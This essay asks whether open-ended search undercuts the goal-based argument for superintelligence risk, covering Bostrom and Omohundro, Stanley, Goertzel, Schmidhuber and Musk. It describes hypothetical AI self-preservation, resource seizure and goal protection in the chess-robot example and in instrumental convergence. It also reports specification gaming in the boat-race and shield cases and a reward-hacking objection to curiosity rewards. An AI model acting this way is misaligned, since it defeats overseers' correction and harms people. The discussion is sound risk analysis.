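# Open-endedness and whether it bears on superintelligence risk

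## The standard risk argument and what open-ended search is

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point. The usual examples are biological evolution and the history of human technology, science and art. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software, have tried since about 1990 to write programs with the same capacity. More recently, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind took up the problem as a possible route to much more capable AI.

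The best-known argument that a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work) would be dangerous starts from the premise that it pursues a goal. Some researchers who study open-ended processes describe them as having no goal. How much this difference matters depends on which steps of the argument require a goal and on the meaning of "open-ended", which researchers define differently.

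### The argument from goals

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its familiar form between 2007 and 2012. It is roughly as follows, with each reference to a goal in italics.

1. People build a superintelligence, and it *has a final goal*: something it wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
2. High intelligence is compatible with *almost any final goal*, so the machine's intelligence is no evidence that it wants what people want.
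3. Its designers fail to give it *exactly the final goal they had in mind*.
4. An agent with *almost any final goal* does better if it survives, gathers resources and keeps *that goal* unchanged. The machine therefore has reason to do these things, whatever else it wants.
5. A superintelligence is good enough at planning, persuasion and engineering to succeed at them.
6. People need the same resources and might try to switch the machine off, so it comes into conflict with them and probably wins.

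Only steps 5 and 6 can be stated without mentioning a goal, and they depend on the earlier steps. Great ability leads to conflict over resources only if something directs that ability at the resources.

Step 2 is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at more or less every point on the graph. By intelligence he meant only skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which can serve any end. His examples are deliberately silly, such as an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind has no room for very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which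 combinations are possible, and Bostrom treated how easily anyone could install a particular goal as a separate question.

Some philosophers think the argument relies too heavily on a narrow sense of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini discuss an objection by Müller and Cannon, who grant orthogonality for means-ends reasoning but hold that a machine could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that included reflecting on its own goals. Müller and Cannon think such a machine would revise a senseless or monstrous goal. Bales et al. reply that many people have endangered large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. This does not refute Müller and Cannon outright, but it makes their objection seem a weak reason to expect such machines to be safe.

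Small-scale evidence for step 3 already exists. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was meant to win a boat-racing video game but was rewarded for points. It steered in circles and collected points without finishing the race. In another experiment, researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped, but it kept collecting them in places that had no monsters. Neither system was dangerous or had a "slightly wrong goal" in the full sense, but both show that a training signal can differ from the designer's intention without anyone noticing in advance.

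Step 4 is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom writes that certain things, once attained, raise the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He built on *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

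*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates the reasoning with a chess robot. The robot's utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, counts only games won against strong players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it has reason to prevent the unplugging, and if the roboticist keeps trying, it has reason to stop the roboticist permanently. More computing power would improve its play and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks. If someone proposes to change the score so that it also rewards checkers, the robot resists, because with the new score it would play less chess. All three behaviours follow from the goal of winning at chess and a score that doesn't penalize harming people, without anyone having given the robot a fear of death, greed or stubbornness.

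Omohundro (2016) later condensed the argument about being switched off in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*: "If your goal is to play good chess", and being turned off means playing no chess, then you should try to avoid being turned off. This conclusion depends on having the goal.

Bostrom derives these goals in the same way. An agent whose final goal extends some way into the future can usually help achieve it by still existing then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to keep its goal unchanged, because its future self will work for the present goal only if it still has it. Bostrom considers this more basic than survival, at least for software, since a program that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy. He also argues that when resources are easy to get, even a modest goal can give an agent reason to acquire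 them without limit. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use everything it can get to keep checking that there are 32.

He also lists exceptions. An agent might change its own goal to win the trust of trading partners, because it wants to become a different sort of agent, or because part of the goal takes more resources to store than it is worth. The claim also covers only "a wide range" of goals. Bales and colleagues mention the goal of doing nothing, which money does not help. They add that the argument depends on whether survival and resources serve the goals future systems will actually have, which might not be typical of possible goals. Several researchers have since tried to prove versions of instrumental convergence mathematically, under assumptions about how goals are distributed.

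All of this depends on step 1. Bales and colleagues observe that orthogonality and instrumental convergence both assume that AI systems will have goals of some kind, and they think this assumption may deserve more scrutiny than it has had. They cite Carlsmith, who supports it by arguing that goal-pursuing systems are very useful for complicated tasks, so people will either build them on purpose or get them as a by-product of training. They also cite Drexler, who argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. Open-endedness raises a different doubt about the assumption. A tool without goals might do nothing until someone gives it a task, whereas an open-ended system would be constantly active and inventive without working toward anything in particular.

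### Search that heads nowhere

*Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017), an essay that introduced the problem to programmers, describes evolution on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm. The run began with something like one simple cell, produced photosynthesis, the flight of birds and human intelligence over billions of years, and has not stopped. Ordinary machine-learning programs, by contrast, converge on a solution or a dead end, and after that there is no point in running them longer. Kenneth Stanley, who was then starting an open-endedness team at OpenAI, said in a 2020 interview (Brain Inspired, *BI 086 Ken Stanley*) that very few machine-learning algorithms were worth running for more than a week or a month, let alone a billion years.

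Human invention has a similar shape. Stanley describes it as a branching tree of discoveries, from fire and wheels to computers and space stations, that "isn't heading anywhere in particular". To show how the branches connect, he recalls that experimenters first used vacuum tubes to study electricity, and other people later built computers out of them. The tube was a stepping stone, an intermediate discovery that makes a later one possible, often without resembling it. Someone trying to build a computer in the early days would have had no obvious reason to start with vacuum tubes.

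Stanley answers the objection that evolution aims at survival and reproduction by calling these a constraint rather than an objective. In machine learning, an objective is a stated target, not yet reached, against which a search scores its candidates. The first organism must already have survived and reproduced, so evolution had no such target. The constraint removes lineages that cannot copy themselves and leaves the rest free to vary. This distinction is partly a choice of words, and a biologist who speaks of maximising fitness is not making a mistake. But it is also substantive, because the need to reproduce does not favour brains over bark, and nobody could have predicted brains from the starting conditions.

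Stanley and colleagues attribute the continuation of the process to a feedback in which each solution creates opportunities for new ones. The absence of an objective doesn't explain why the process keeps going. Trees, for example, are one solution to the problem of staying alive, and they gave giraffes another, eating leaves from high branches. Most artificial systems of the time lacked this feedback. A program that searches for new ways to walk, or new routes through a maze, eventually runs out of interesting ones because nothing it finds creates new possibilities.

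### A definition that depends on an observer

Researchers argued for decades about how to define open-endedness, and Stanley has said that he cares more about why it is interesting. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a group at Google DeepMind, offers a formal definition as groundwork for the claim in its title. The definition involves a system, an observer and a loss. The system produces a sequence of artifacts of any kind, such as designs, programs, behaviours or theorems. The observer watches the artifacts arrive and uses them to predict future ones. The loss measures how inaccurate the observer's predictions are.

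Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the loss when an observer who has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ predicts the artifact that appears at the later time $T$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever is random in the system. The system is *novel* to the observer if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and choose any future artifact. Somewhere after it comes another that the frozen observer would find harder to predict. Difficulty need not rise steadily, and a run of easy artifacts does no harm, but there is never a hardest one. The system is *learnable* if

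$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall T>t'>t:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is learnable to an observer if seeing more of its history makes the observer better at predicting any given future artifact. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for that observer if and only if it is both novel and learnable.

Two imaginary televisions show why the definition needs both halves. The first shows pure static. Suppose its screen is a single pixel that takes one of 256 shades with equal probability, and measure loss in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions still needed to identify the shade. No predictor can do better than 8 bits on average. A viewer who starts out believing that dark shades are more common does worse than that and improves with watching, so Hughes and colleagues count the static as learnable. (Strictly, it stops being learnable once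 the viewer reaches 8 bits, because the inequality holds only if loss falls.) The static is not novel in any case. If the viewer's knowledge is frozen at any moment, the shade a thousand frames from now is no harder to predict than the next one, since both come from the same distribution.

If a remote control occasionally switches the television to a channel with its own arbitrary distribution, each switch can surprise the viewer, because what they learned about the old channel no longer applies. The system may well be novel, then, but it is not learnable, because the channels are unrelated. Watching the present channel for another hour does not help predict a frame from a channel that has not come up yet, so the loss on that frame does not fall as the history grows.

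Something like the output of a good research laboratory passes both tests. Hughes and colleagues imagine a student at a rival laboratory who reads its papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics harder still, but reading the earlier papers always helps in predicting the later ones. The student pays attention to each paper's method and ignores its font. The definition accounts for interestingness in this way, through the choice of loss, which determines which features of an artifact the observer tries to predict. The observer must choose the loss without knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could discard the system's output, invent something better and credit the system with it.

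Whether a system counts as open-ended therefore depends on who is observing it. A stream of new aircraft designs is unpredictable to a mouse, but the mouse learns nothing from it. An aerospace engineer finds it both surprising and instructive, while an alien who knew vastly more about flight would find nothing new in it. The judgment also depends on how long the observer watches. DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained on games in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept acquiring unexpected skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended, with that month as its horizon. Stanley would rate it lower, because he reserves the term "strong open-endedness" for processes that never end and finds those that surprise people for a while and then stop far less interesting.

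### One word, two meanings

The disagreement over AdA is one of degree. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, exposes a difference in kind. Hughes and colleagues present it as their first archetype of an open-ended system. The artifacts are the successive policies that the program goes through in training, a policy being a rule for choosing moves. They contain moves that a professional would hardly ever play and that nevertheless win. Professionals who study them improve, and the program then finds new policies that beat the improved professionals. So for a human expert the sequence is both novel and learnable. (For an oracle that already knew perfect play it would hold no novelty, and an average player would at some point stop being able to learn from it.)

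Yet DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win, so a policy that plays strangely and loses gets no credit for its strangeness. The people who built the system chose this measure of success beforehand, and it never changes. It stays the same even in self-play, where the program's opponent is itself and so improves along with it, though someone might cite that improvement as a reason to call AlphaGo open-ended in Stanley's sense.

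Stanley uses "open-ended" to describe a process that runs without a fixed objective. Hughes and colleagues use it to describe a system's output, as judged by an observer, and neither inequality in their definition refers to how the system chooses what to make next. They do remark that open-ended systems "often lack well-defined objectives", but this describes typical cases and is not part of the definition. A system can have either property without the other. AlphaGo has a fixed objective and open-ended output, while television static has no objective and its output is not open-ended. Evolution is open-ended in both senses. A language model trained once on a fixed body of text is open-ended in neither, because its training has an objective (predict the next word) and an observer who had learned the distribution of the text would meet no further surprises.

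An argument about goals can therefore hold under one meaning and fail under the other. Under the meaning that concerns output, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips would be as open-ended as AlphaGo if it kept inventing new alloys, factories and sources of energy to make them, and human engineers found every invention surprising and learned from each. All six steps of the risk argument would still apply to it unchanged. Under the meaning that concerns destinations, the argument has a problem at its first step. If a system really is heading nowhere, there is no final goal for its designers to get slightly wrong, and survival and resources are not obviously a means to anything.

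It is easy to slip from one meaning to the other. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safety of open-ended AI agents, adopts the definition by novelty and learnability and restates both inequalities. It also describes open-ended AI as adapting "without being given an explicit goal" and contrasts it with AI that optimises for fixed objectives. AlphaGo satisfies the formulas, according to Hughes and colleagues, but doesn't fit this description because it has a fixed objective. Some of the paper's claims about unpredictability follow from the formulas alone, but its claim that alignment is a distinct problem for open-ended systems also requires assuming that they have no fixed objective.

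### Processes and agents

Open-endedness, in the sense of having no destination, can belong to a process rather than an agent. Examples include evolution, a population of programs that a researcher breeds on a computer, and the research community of a whole discipline. None of these weighs options and acts on its preferences. Stanley said in the Brain Inspired interview that evolution is open-ended but not curious, because it is not an entity. He added that people are different, as are some learning programs that can explore out of curiosity.

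An *open-ended process* is a search, a population or a research programme that keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point. An *open-ended agent* is a single AI that chooses its actions by what it finds interesting rather than by a fixed final goal. Stanley and colleagues discussed both ideas in 2017. They suggested that an open-ended process might one day produce artificial intelligence, as evolution produced human intelligence. They also suggested that open-endedness might be part of general intelligence, since people invent new problems for themselves as well as solving the ones they are given. Either suggestion could be true without the other.

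The risk argument is about agents, and its first step is that a particular machine has a final goal. This can be true even if the machine is produced by, or is part of, a process that has no goal. Evolution has no goal, yet it has produced animals that pursue food and mates and flee from predators. Physics as a whole has no known endpoint, but individual physicists pursue the aims stated in their grant proposals. A goal-directed organization can also support open-ended work, as when a company run only for profit funds a laboratory where people follow their curiosity.

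An open-ended agent would be a more direct challenge, because it would be the machine that step 1 describes, but without a final goal. Stanley does make a claim of this sort. The host of Doom Debates' *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead* (2025) introduced Stanley's position as the view that superintelligent AI will not be guided by goals. Evolution and technology, the two main examples of open-endedness, cannot establish that claim by themselves, because both are processes. A conclusion about a machine's motives also requires the premise that the machine will resemble the process rather than the creatures and inventors it produced.

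## Kenneth Stanley's case that superintelligence will follow interests, not goals

Stanley thinks a superintelligence would resemble the process because it could not be superintelligent otherwise. This view draws on *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), a book about discovery that he wrote with his former student Joel Lehman. He applied its ideas to AI risk in a Doom Debates episode released on 6 January 2025, where he debated the host, Liron Shapira. Shapira expects a superintelligence to be a very powerful optimiser, meaning a system that picks the actions that best achieve its goal.

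Stanley argued in conversation and not in numbered steps, but his case comes to this:

1. The most distinctive thing about human intelligence is divergent creativity, the ability to keep inventing new and interesting things that branch off in many directions.
2. Anything that deserves the name of superintelligence must have this ability.
3. A mind that has it decides what to do next by what interests it, with no destination in view.
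4. A superintelligence will therefore not be an optimiser, and people who model it as one will misjudge both what it will do and how to make it safe.

Stanley offers a good deal of evidence that discovery works without a set objective, but much less for the claim his argument about risk depends on, that a mind capable of discovery would have no final goals.

### The case against objectives

The book grew out of an experiment called Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and his students built in 2007. It showed visitors a set of images and let them choose one to have "children", or slightly altered copies. As he recounts in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, a small neural network generated each image, and the program made the children by changing that network at random. Visitors could publish the images they found, and other people could continue breeding from them.

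The first images were blobs and the networks had no training data, yet people bred recognisable butterflies, skulls and cars. Stanley's group noticed that the people who bred these pictures had not been looking for them until near the end. Stanley once clicked on what looked like an alien's face and several generations later had a racing car. Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes this as a turning point in his work.

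Stanley and Lehman concluded that pursuing an ambitious objective can keep people from achieving it. Someone trying to breed a car would have discarded the alien face because it looks nothing like a car, and so lost the line of descent that led to one. In the debate, Stanley said that modest objectives work, meaning those whose stepping stones are already in place. Distant ones fail, in his view, because nobody can tell which of today's discoveries lead to them.

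Picbreeder is in one respect a better parallel for an AI than evolution is, because its users did choose images by interest. But they presumably had many goals outside the website. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a mind which searches by interest has no particular goals, even though it is good evidence about how to search for pictures.

### Survival as a constraint

Stanley's other main example is evolution. He and Shapira discussed at length his claim that survival and reproduction are constraints rather than objectives. Shapira objected that an animal with a patch of light-sensitive cells survives better if a mutation makes the patch more sensitive, and that a series of such mutations looks very much like optimisation.

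Stanley granted this for small changes but denied that it explains the diversity of life. People have fewer offspring than bacteria and a smaller combined mass, so it is hard to name a quantity that evolution was increasing between bacteria and people. He said much of evolution consists of escaping competition by finding a new way to live. Each new species also becomes a stepping stone from which others can arise. His example was bilateral symmetry, a body plan with matching left and right sides, which he considers crucial to the later evolution of intelligence. It appeared in creatures like flatworms, in which an intelligence test would have shown no progress.

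This is the best-argued part of his case. It is a good reason not to picture evolution as one long climb toward intelligence, but it is less useful as a guide to minds. Stanley also said in the debate that what matters in evolution is what is interesting, not what has higher fitness. But he and other observers are the ones who find things interesting, and their interest doesn't affect which mutations survive.

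Stanley distinguishes constraints from objectives and accepts that inventors need constraints, though he is commonly misread as wanting them to do whatever they like. In Lux Capital's podcast conversation *The future of science in an age of spending cuts*, he says that an AI laboratory should not support finger painting unless somebody can explain what it has to do with AI. He calls this a constraint, and says every open-ended system has some because a search without any would be purely random and useless. His position therefore leaves room for safety rules that limit what an AI following its interests may do.

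### From creativity to superintelligence

Stanley's main evidence that creativity is the distinctive human ability is civilisation. In the Lux Capital conversation, he says human intelligence is the fuel underneath civilisation's branching tree of inventions. He often adds that we remember people for their ideas, not their test scores. This is a reason to value creativity, but not much of a reason to think it is what makes intelligence powerful. Evolution is open-ended without any intelligence, so civilisation's open-endedness might come partly from something other than individual minds, such as the number of people and their habit of copying and improving each other's work.

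Some researchers also define intelligence in a way that excludes this kind of creativity. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of machine reasoning, defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) write that Chollet treats open-endedness as something beyond intelligence, while Stanley treats it as central. Under Chollet's definition, a machine that could learn any skill faster than any person would count as highly intelligent even if it did nothing until someone gave it a task. Budd and Scarfe agree with Stanley that robust reasoning needs something like creativity, but they hold that an artificial intelligence need not be an agent.

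Part of this dispute is about what the word "superintelligent" means. In Tech Brew's *Lila Sciences aims to build AI that thinks outside the box* (2025), Stanley says that a system without genuine creativity is "not at the human level, no matter what else you can do". Stanley could decline to call a machine superintelligent if it had no interests of its own, even if it planned, persuaded and engineered far better than any person. The machine would be just as dangerous whatever it was called, because the risk argument depends on its abilities.

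His answer is that such a machine could not get far ahead of people. He told Shapira that nobody can foresee which discoveries will lead to which, and that a superintelligence would have better hypotheses but would still have to test them and build on the results. They disagreed over whether a sufficiently intelligent mind could have set out to build a computer in 1844 and succeeded. When Shapira asked whether some AI would dominate people in optimising ability, Stanley said no. He thought people might already be near the peak, though he did not know. He agreed that people optimise better than chimpanzees do but did not think this was the important difference between them.

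This claim is about the world rather than the meaning of a word, so it gives his case more support. He drew on the history of technology to give reasons for the part about foresight. He described his suggestion that people are near the peak as closer to a guess.

Stanley has since offered another reason to doubt that optimisation leads to creativity. In 2025 he, Lehman and two colleagues compared Picbreeder's networks with ordinary networks trained to reproduce the same images. In the network for a Picbreeder skull, changing a single connection opened or closed the mouth. The trained network drew an almost identical skull, but changing one of its connections might make an eye vanish or dent one cheek. Stanley told The Jim Rutt Show that large language models are probably tangled inside in a similar way, and that this would limit what they can imagine. The networks in the comparison had only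 dozens to hundreds of connections, while a language model has billions, and he concedes that the extent of the problem in large models is unknown. Even if the result carries over, it supports the view that training toward an objective makes a system less creative, but doesn't show whether a creative system has goals.

### Interests in place of goals

The risk argument assumes that a superintelligence has a final goal. Stanley's claim that a creative mind has no destination contradicts this assumption. He argues that a superintelligence would understand how discovery works, so it would recognise that heading straight for a distant goal is futile and would not organise itself that way. In his view, it would have interests instead, and a machine without interests could not be superintelligent.

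But Stanley's argument describes how a mind would look for things and leaves open what it wants them for. He told Lux Capital that a firm with a very profitable business should pay for a laboratory where researchers follow their curiosity, as a defence against a newcomer who may one day invent something that destroys the business. The firm would still want profit, and would fund aimless research to protect it. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips and fully agreed with *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* could likewise spend most of its time on whatever it found interesting, expecting some of that work to eventually help with the paperclips.

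Stanley has a partial reply, though he makes it about companies. A firm's objectives tend to influence its laboratory even when managers promise freedom, because researchers notice who gets the bonuses and drift back toward work that pays. A mind with a strong final goal might likewise interfere with its own curiosity, and would then explore less well than a mind without one. But Stanley also thinks that firms can protect such laboratories if their leaders take the matter seriously. A strong goal would therefore make exploration harder but not impossible, and a superintelligence might manage the problem better than a chief executive does. Stanley has argued that strong goals hinder creativity, but he has only asserted that a superintelligence would have none.

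It is also unclear how an interest differs from a final goal. When Shapira asked what "interesting" means, Stanley said that it was subjective but that people find many of the same things interesting. Someone who wants to know what is on Pluto, for no further reason, seems to have a small final goal in Bostrom's sense.

Stanley distinguished interests from goals most clearly when Shapira asked whether a superintelligence that became interested in going to Pluto might enslave humanity to get there. Stanley thought not, because it would have many other interests and would sacrifice them by taking extreme measures for one. An agent that wanted only to reach Pluto could turn every factory on Earth over to rockets without losing anything it cared about, but one that was also curious about whales, music and number theory would lose a great deal.

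This is a reason for restraint, but it comes from the number of things the agent wants. An agent with many final goals would have the same reason, so the example doesn't show that interests are in themselves safer than goals. The reason is also weaker when one act serves many interests at once, as gathering energy or computing power might.

Shapira also asked whether Stanley expected instrumental convergence in a superintelligence. Stanley said no, because people who expect it assume that such systems will converge on goal-oriented behaviour, and he rejects that assumption. He is disputing the first step of the risk argument, not the later reasoning that a system with a goal would want to survive. His answer also leaves open whether a mind that follows its interests would have its own reasons to resist shutdown, since it can't explore anything once it is off. Shapira did not press him on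 that point at the time.

### A different kind of danger

Stanley still thought superintelligence could be dangerous. He called open-endedness "a different kind of danger" and wanted people to grapple with it. He declined to put a number on the probability of catastrophe, saying only that it was above zero and that his sense of it changed from day to day. He accepted that some form of intelligence could dominate people as people dominate monkeys, and that some things are both interesting and dangerous. He complained that both optimists and pessimists ignore open-endedness, so their precautions may not fit the system they eventually face. His own proposals were tentative, and the main one was to require human approval for an AI's large decisions.

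He also told Shapira that he had stopped doing machine-learning research in large part because he was worried about AI. After leaving OpenAI in 2022, he had co-founded Maven, a social network that encourages chance encounters instead of rewarding popularity. He said he had not been sure he could be proud of his earlier work.

Within months of the broadcast he was back in AI research, at Lila Sciences, a company that aims to build "scientific superintelligence". Lila runs laboratories in which AI systems propose experiments and robots carry them out. By September 2026, according to Lila Sciences, his open-endedness team had nine members, including Lehman, and Stanley called its subject "mission critical" for the company. Lila's job advertisement *Machine Learning Scientist, Open-Endedness (Level Flexible)* describes the aim as a continual chain of "deep transformative creativity" far beyond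 what current models do. The team planned to release a set of papers in the autumn of 2026, with a white paper on how to generate ideas, judge whether they are interesting, explore how models represent them, and run an endless loop of hypothesis and experiment.

Stanley's view of what AI lacks has not changed much. In May 2025 he told Tech Brew that AI was not yet reliably creative. He said that solving a problem somebody else has posed is different from having an interesting idea without knowing what the problem is. He does not mention the worries he had described to Shapira in either the Tech Brew article or Lila's profile.

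Lila seems to be building something closer to an open-ended process than an open-ended agent. Its projects include searches for new mRNA medicines and for quantum dots, which are crystals useful in electronics. David D'Ambrosio, one of Stanley's researchers, says in the company's profile that "a grounded goal" helps to focus the work. If the team succeeds, that would support Stanley's claim that hard discoveries need open-ended search, but it wouldn't show whether a superintelligence would have final goals.

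### An earlier version of the idea

Other people had already used open-endedness to attack the picture of AI as an optimiser. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas treat intelligence as a kind of self-organisation, in which the intelligent system and its surroundings keep changing each other in ways the system can only partly know. Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems and hopes to see machines that far exceed people, used their idea to argue against Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name.

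Goertzel describes an open-ended intelligence that does have goals. It pursues several, revises them, invents new ones and may suddenly give up one it has long cherished. He compares this to the development of a child, who becomes interested in fundamentally different things as well as getting better at obtaining what it already wants. Bostrom expects a capable agent to protect its final goal from change, but Goertzel thinks an agent that did so could never develop in this way.

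He supports this with an argument about competition. An AI willing to build any successor it can think of has more designs to choose from than one that will build only successors with the same identity as itself, so it will probably produce the stronger successor. An AI that insists on keeping the same goal through every change to itself has a similar handicap. This is a clever reply to the claim that advanced systems would preserve themselves and their goals, but it is an odd source of comfort, because the winners would be systems "simply concerned with creating the most powerful successor systems", and people might have as much to fear from those as from a paperclip maximiser. Goertzel doubts that powerful AIs would compete in this simple way, so his optimism doesn't depend on the argument.

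Goertzel's other objections concern probability. He allows that almost any goal might in principle go with almost any level of intelligence, but points out that thermodynamics also allows, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robotic chicken. He argues that the minds people build and teach will not be a random draw from all possible minds. And when Bostrom writes that certain means would be useful for a "wide range" of goals, Goertzel objects that this could mean 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent. These are fair points against anyone who treats the orthogonality thesis as proof of disaster, but they leave the probability of disaster unknown, so they give no more reason for reassurance than for alarm.

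Weaver rejects orthogonality outright. He told Goertzel that competence and goals evolve together and determine each other, so nobody can seriously separate them, but he gave no argument for this in that exchange. Goertzel is confident that a superintelligence would not pursue anything as stupid as paperclips, but this is largely an intuition about how complex systems organise themselves.

Goertzel found open-endedness more reassuring than Stanley did. If intelligence is open-ended, he wrote, the dangers "no longer appear to loom so large". He thinks open-endedness makes a paperclip maximiser unlikely, but also removes any guarantee that a friendly machine stays friendly. He agrees with Bostrom that an AI free to modify itself would probably stop pursuing the human-friendly goals it started with. In a later debate, *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, he suggested that a superintelligence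 might well converge on compassionate values even if it started out nasty. That would be good for people, but it would also mean that the machine's values tended toward a particular outcome instead of changing open-endedly.

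## The claim that a curious AI would spare humanity

Goertzel hoped that a superintelligence would eventually become compassionate. Others hope that it will be curious, and expect a curious AI to keep people alive because people are interesting. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, have defended versions of this idea. Unlike Stanley, they can accept that a superintelligence would have a final goal. Curiosity would be that goal, and they hope it would be harmless.

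### Curiosity measured in bits

Schmidhuber's theory starts from data compression. A program can shrink a file by finding a regularity and storing it once instead of storing every instance. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) treats understanding the world as compression too. For example, Newton's law of gravity is a short formula, and anyone who knows it can record many observations of falling apples in far fewer bits.

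His curious agent works as follows.

1. It stores everything it has observed and done.
2. A compressor, such as a neural network that predicts what comes next, encodes this history in as few bits as it can. The better it predicts, the fewer bits it needs.
3. The compressor keeps learning. From time to time the agent checks how many bits the old and new versions need for the same history, and the saving is its reward.
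4. A second learning program chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward of this kind in future.

If $C(p,h)$ is the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs for the history $h$, the simplest version of the reward is

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}},h) - C(p_{\text{new}},h).$$

The count has to include the compressor's own rules. Otherwise it could memorise the history and appear to have compressed it to nothing.

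Suppose the agent watches a lamp for 1,000 seconds and records each second whether it is on or off. At first it sees no pattern and uses 1,000 bits, one for each second. Then it notices that the lamp repeats the same ten-second sequence. It can replace the record with a rule that takes perhaps 60 bits, ten for the sequence and fifty for the instruction to repeat it, so its reward is the 940 bits saved. Watching for another 1,000 seconds brings almost no further reward, because the rule already covers them. If the lamp had flickered at random, the agent would still have needed about 1,000 bits after looking for a pattern, and its reward would have been zero.

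Schmidhuber's examples of boredom are a dark room, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and a screen full of static. His earliest design, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors instead of improvements in prediction, so the agent might never leave the screen. Under his later measure, a thing is interesting only while the agent is getting better at understanding it.

This agent invents its own experiments, but always in pursuit of one fixed quantity, so it is not open-ended in the strict sense, and the first step of the risk argument applies to it. The 2008 paper tries to explain curiosity, art and science, and Schmidhuber explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity may do harm and "kill the cat".

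### Fascination, then indifference

Juergen Schmidhuber has been more definite in interviews. In an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast recorded in 2018, he predicted that intelligent machines would at first be fascinated by life and by the civilisation they came from. Once they understood these things, they would lose interest, as anybody does, and find each other more interesting. He thought that in the long run people would have a sort of "protection through lack of interest".

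Schmidhuber has repeated parts of this argument for years. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he wrote that some AIs would stay fascinated with life at least until they fully understood it, while most would turn to space, because the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. He told BCG, a consulting firm, that being smarter than ants does not lead people to kill them. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he adds that AIs that cannot set their own goals will never become as smart as those that can, which is close to Stanley's view. According to the published summary of a 2025 interview, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, he also expects AI scientists to want to protect life.

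So people would be protected first by the AIs' curiosity about them and then by the AIs' indifference. The first protection is temporary by Schmidhuber's own theory, since a curious agent loses interest in whatever it has understood. The second works only if the AIs never want anything that people are using. People rarely set out to kill ants, but they pour concrete over nests when they want the site. A paperclip maximiser is also indifferent to people, and in the standard argument this indifference is what makes it dangerous.

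The abundance of space is a better reason for hope than an AI's indifference to humans. But an AI industry would start on Earth, where the factories and power stations are, and Schmidhuber expects it to then transform the whole solar system. Anyone who makes this argument would have to explain why that industry would leave Earth and its sunlight alone. Schmidhuber's answer in the 2017 essay is partly that people shouldn't mind too much. He wrote "But that's OK" about his prediction that humans would play no significant role in spreading intelligence through the cosmos.

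### Musk's proposal

Musk wanted an AI that was "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking", and thought it would favour humanity because humanity is "just much more interesting than not". He said that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He made this case in an online discussion about xAI in July 2023 and in a later follow-up, and the blogger Scott Alexander quotes it in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

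He preferred this to programming morality into the machine, which would require someone to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good might flip into the opposite. Alexander sympathises with the first concern but sees little evidence for the second. He points out that if such flips did happen, a maximally curious AI could also flip and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

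Musk presented the idea as the best he could come up with and did not offer a formal measure of curiosity. His plan therefore needs either a formula for curiosity, such as Schmidhuber's, or a way to train an AI to be curious by example.

### The machine that reveals a key

The best-known objection to Schmidhuber's formula came in 2009 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. He was in the audience when Schmidhuber spoke at a conference called the Singularity Summit. By Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal to give an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could score much higher by building a device that encrypts a long run of 1s and 0s with a secret key, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key.

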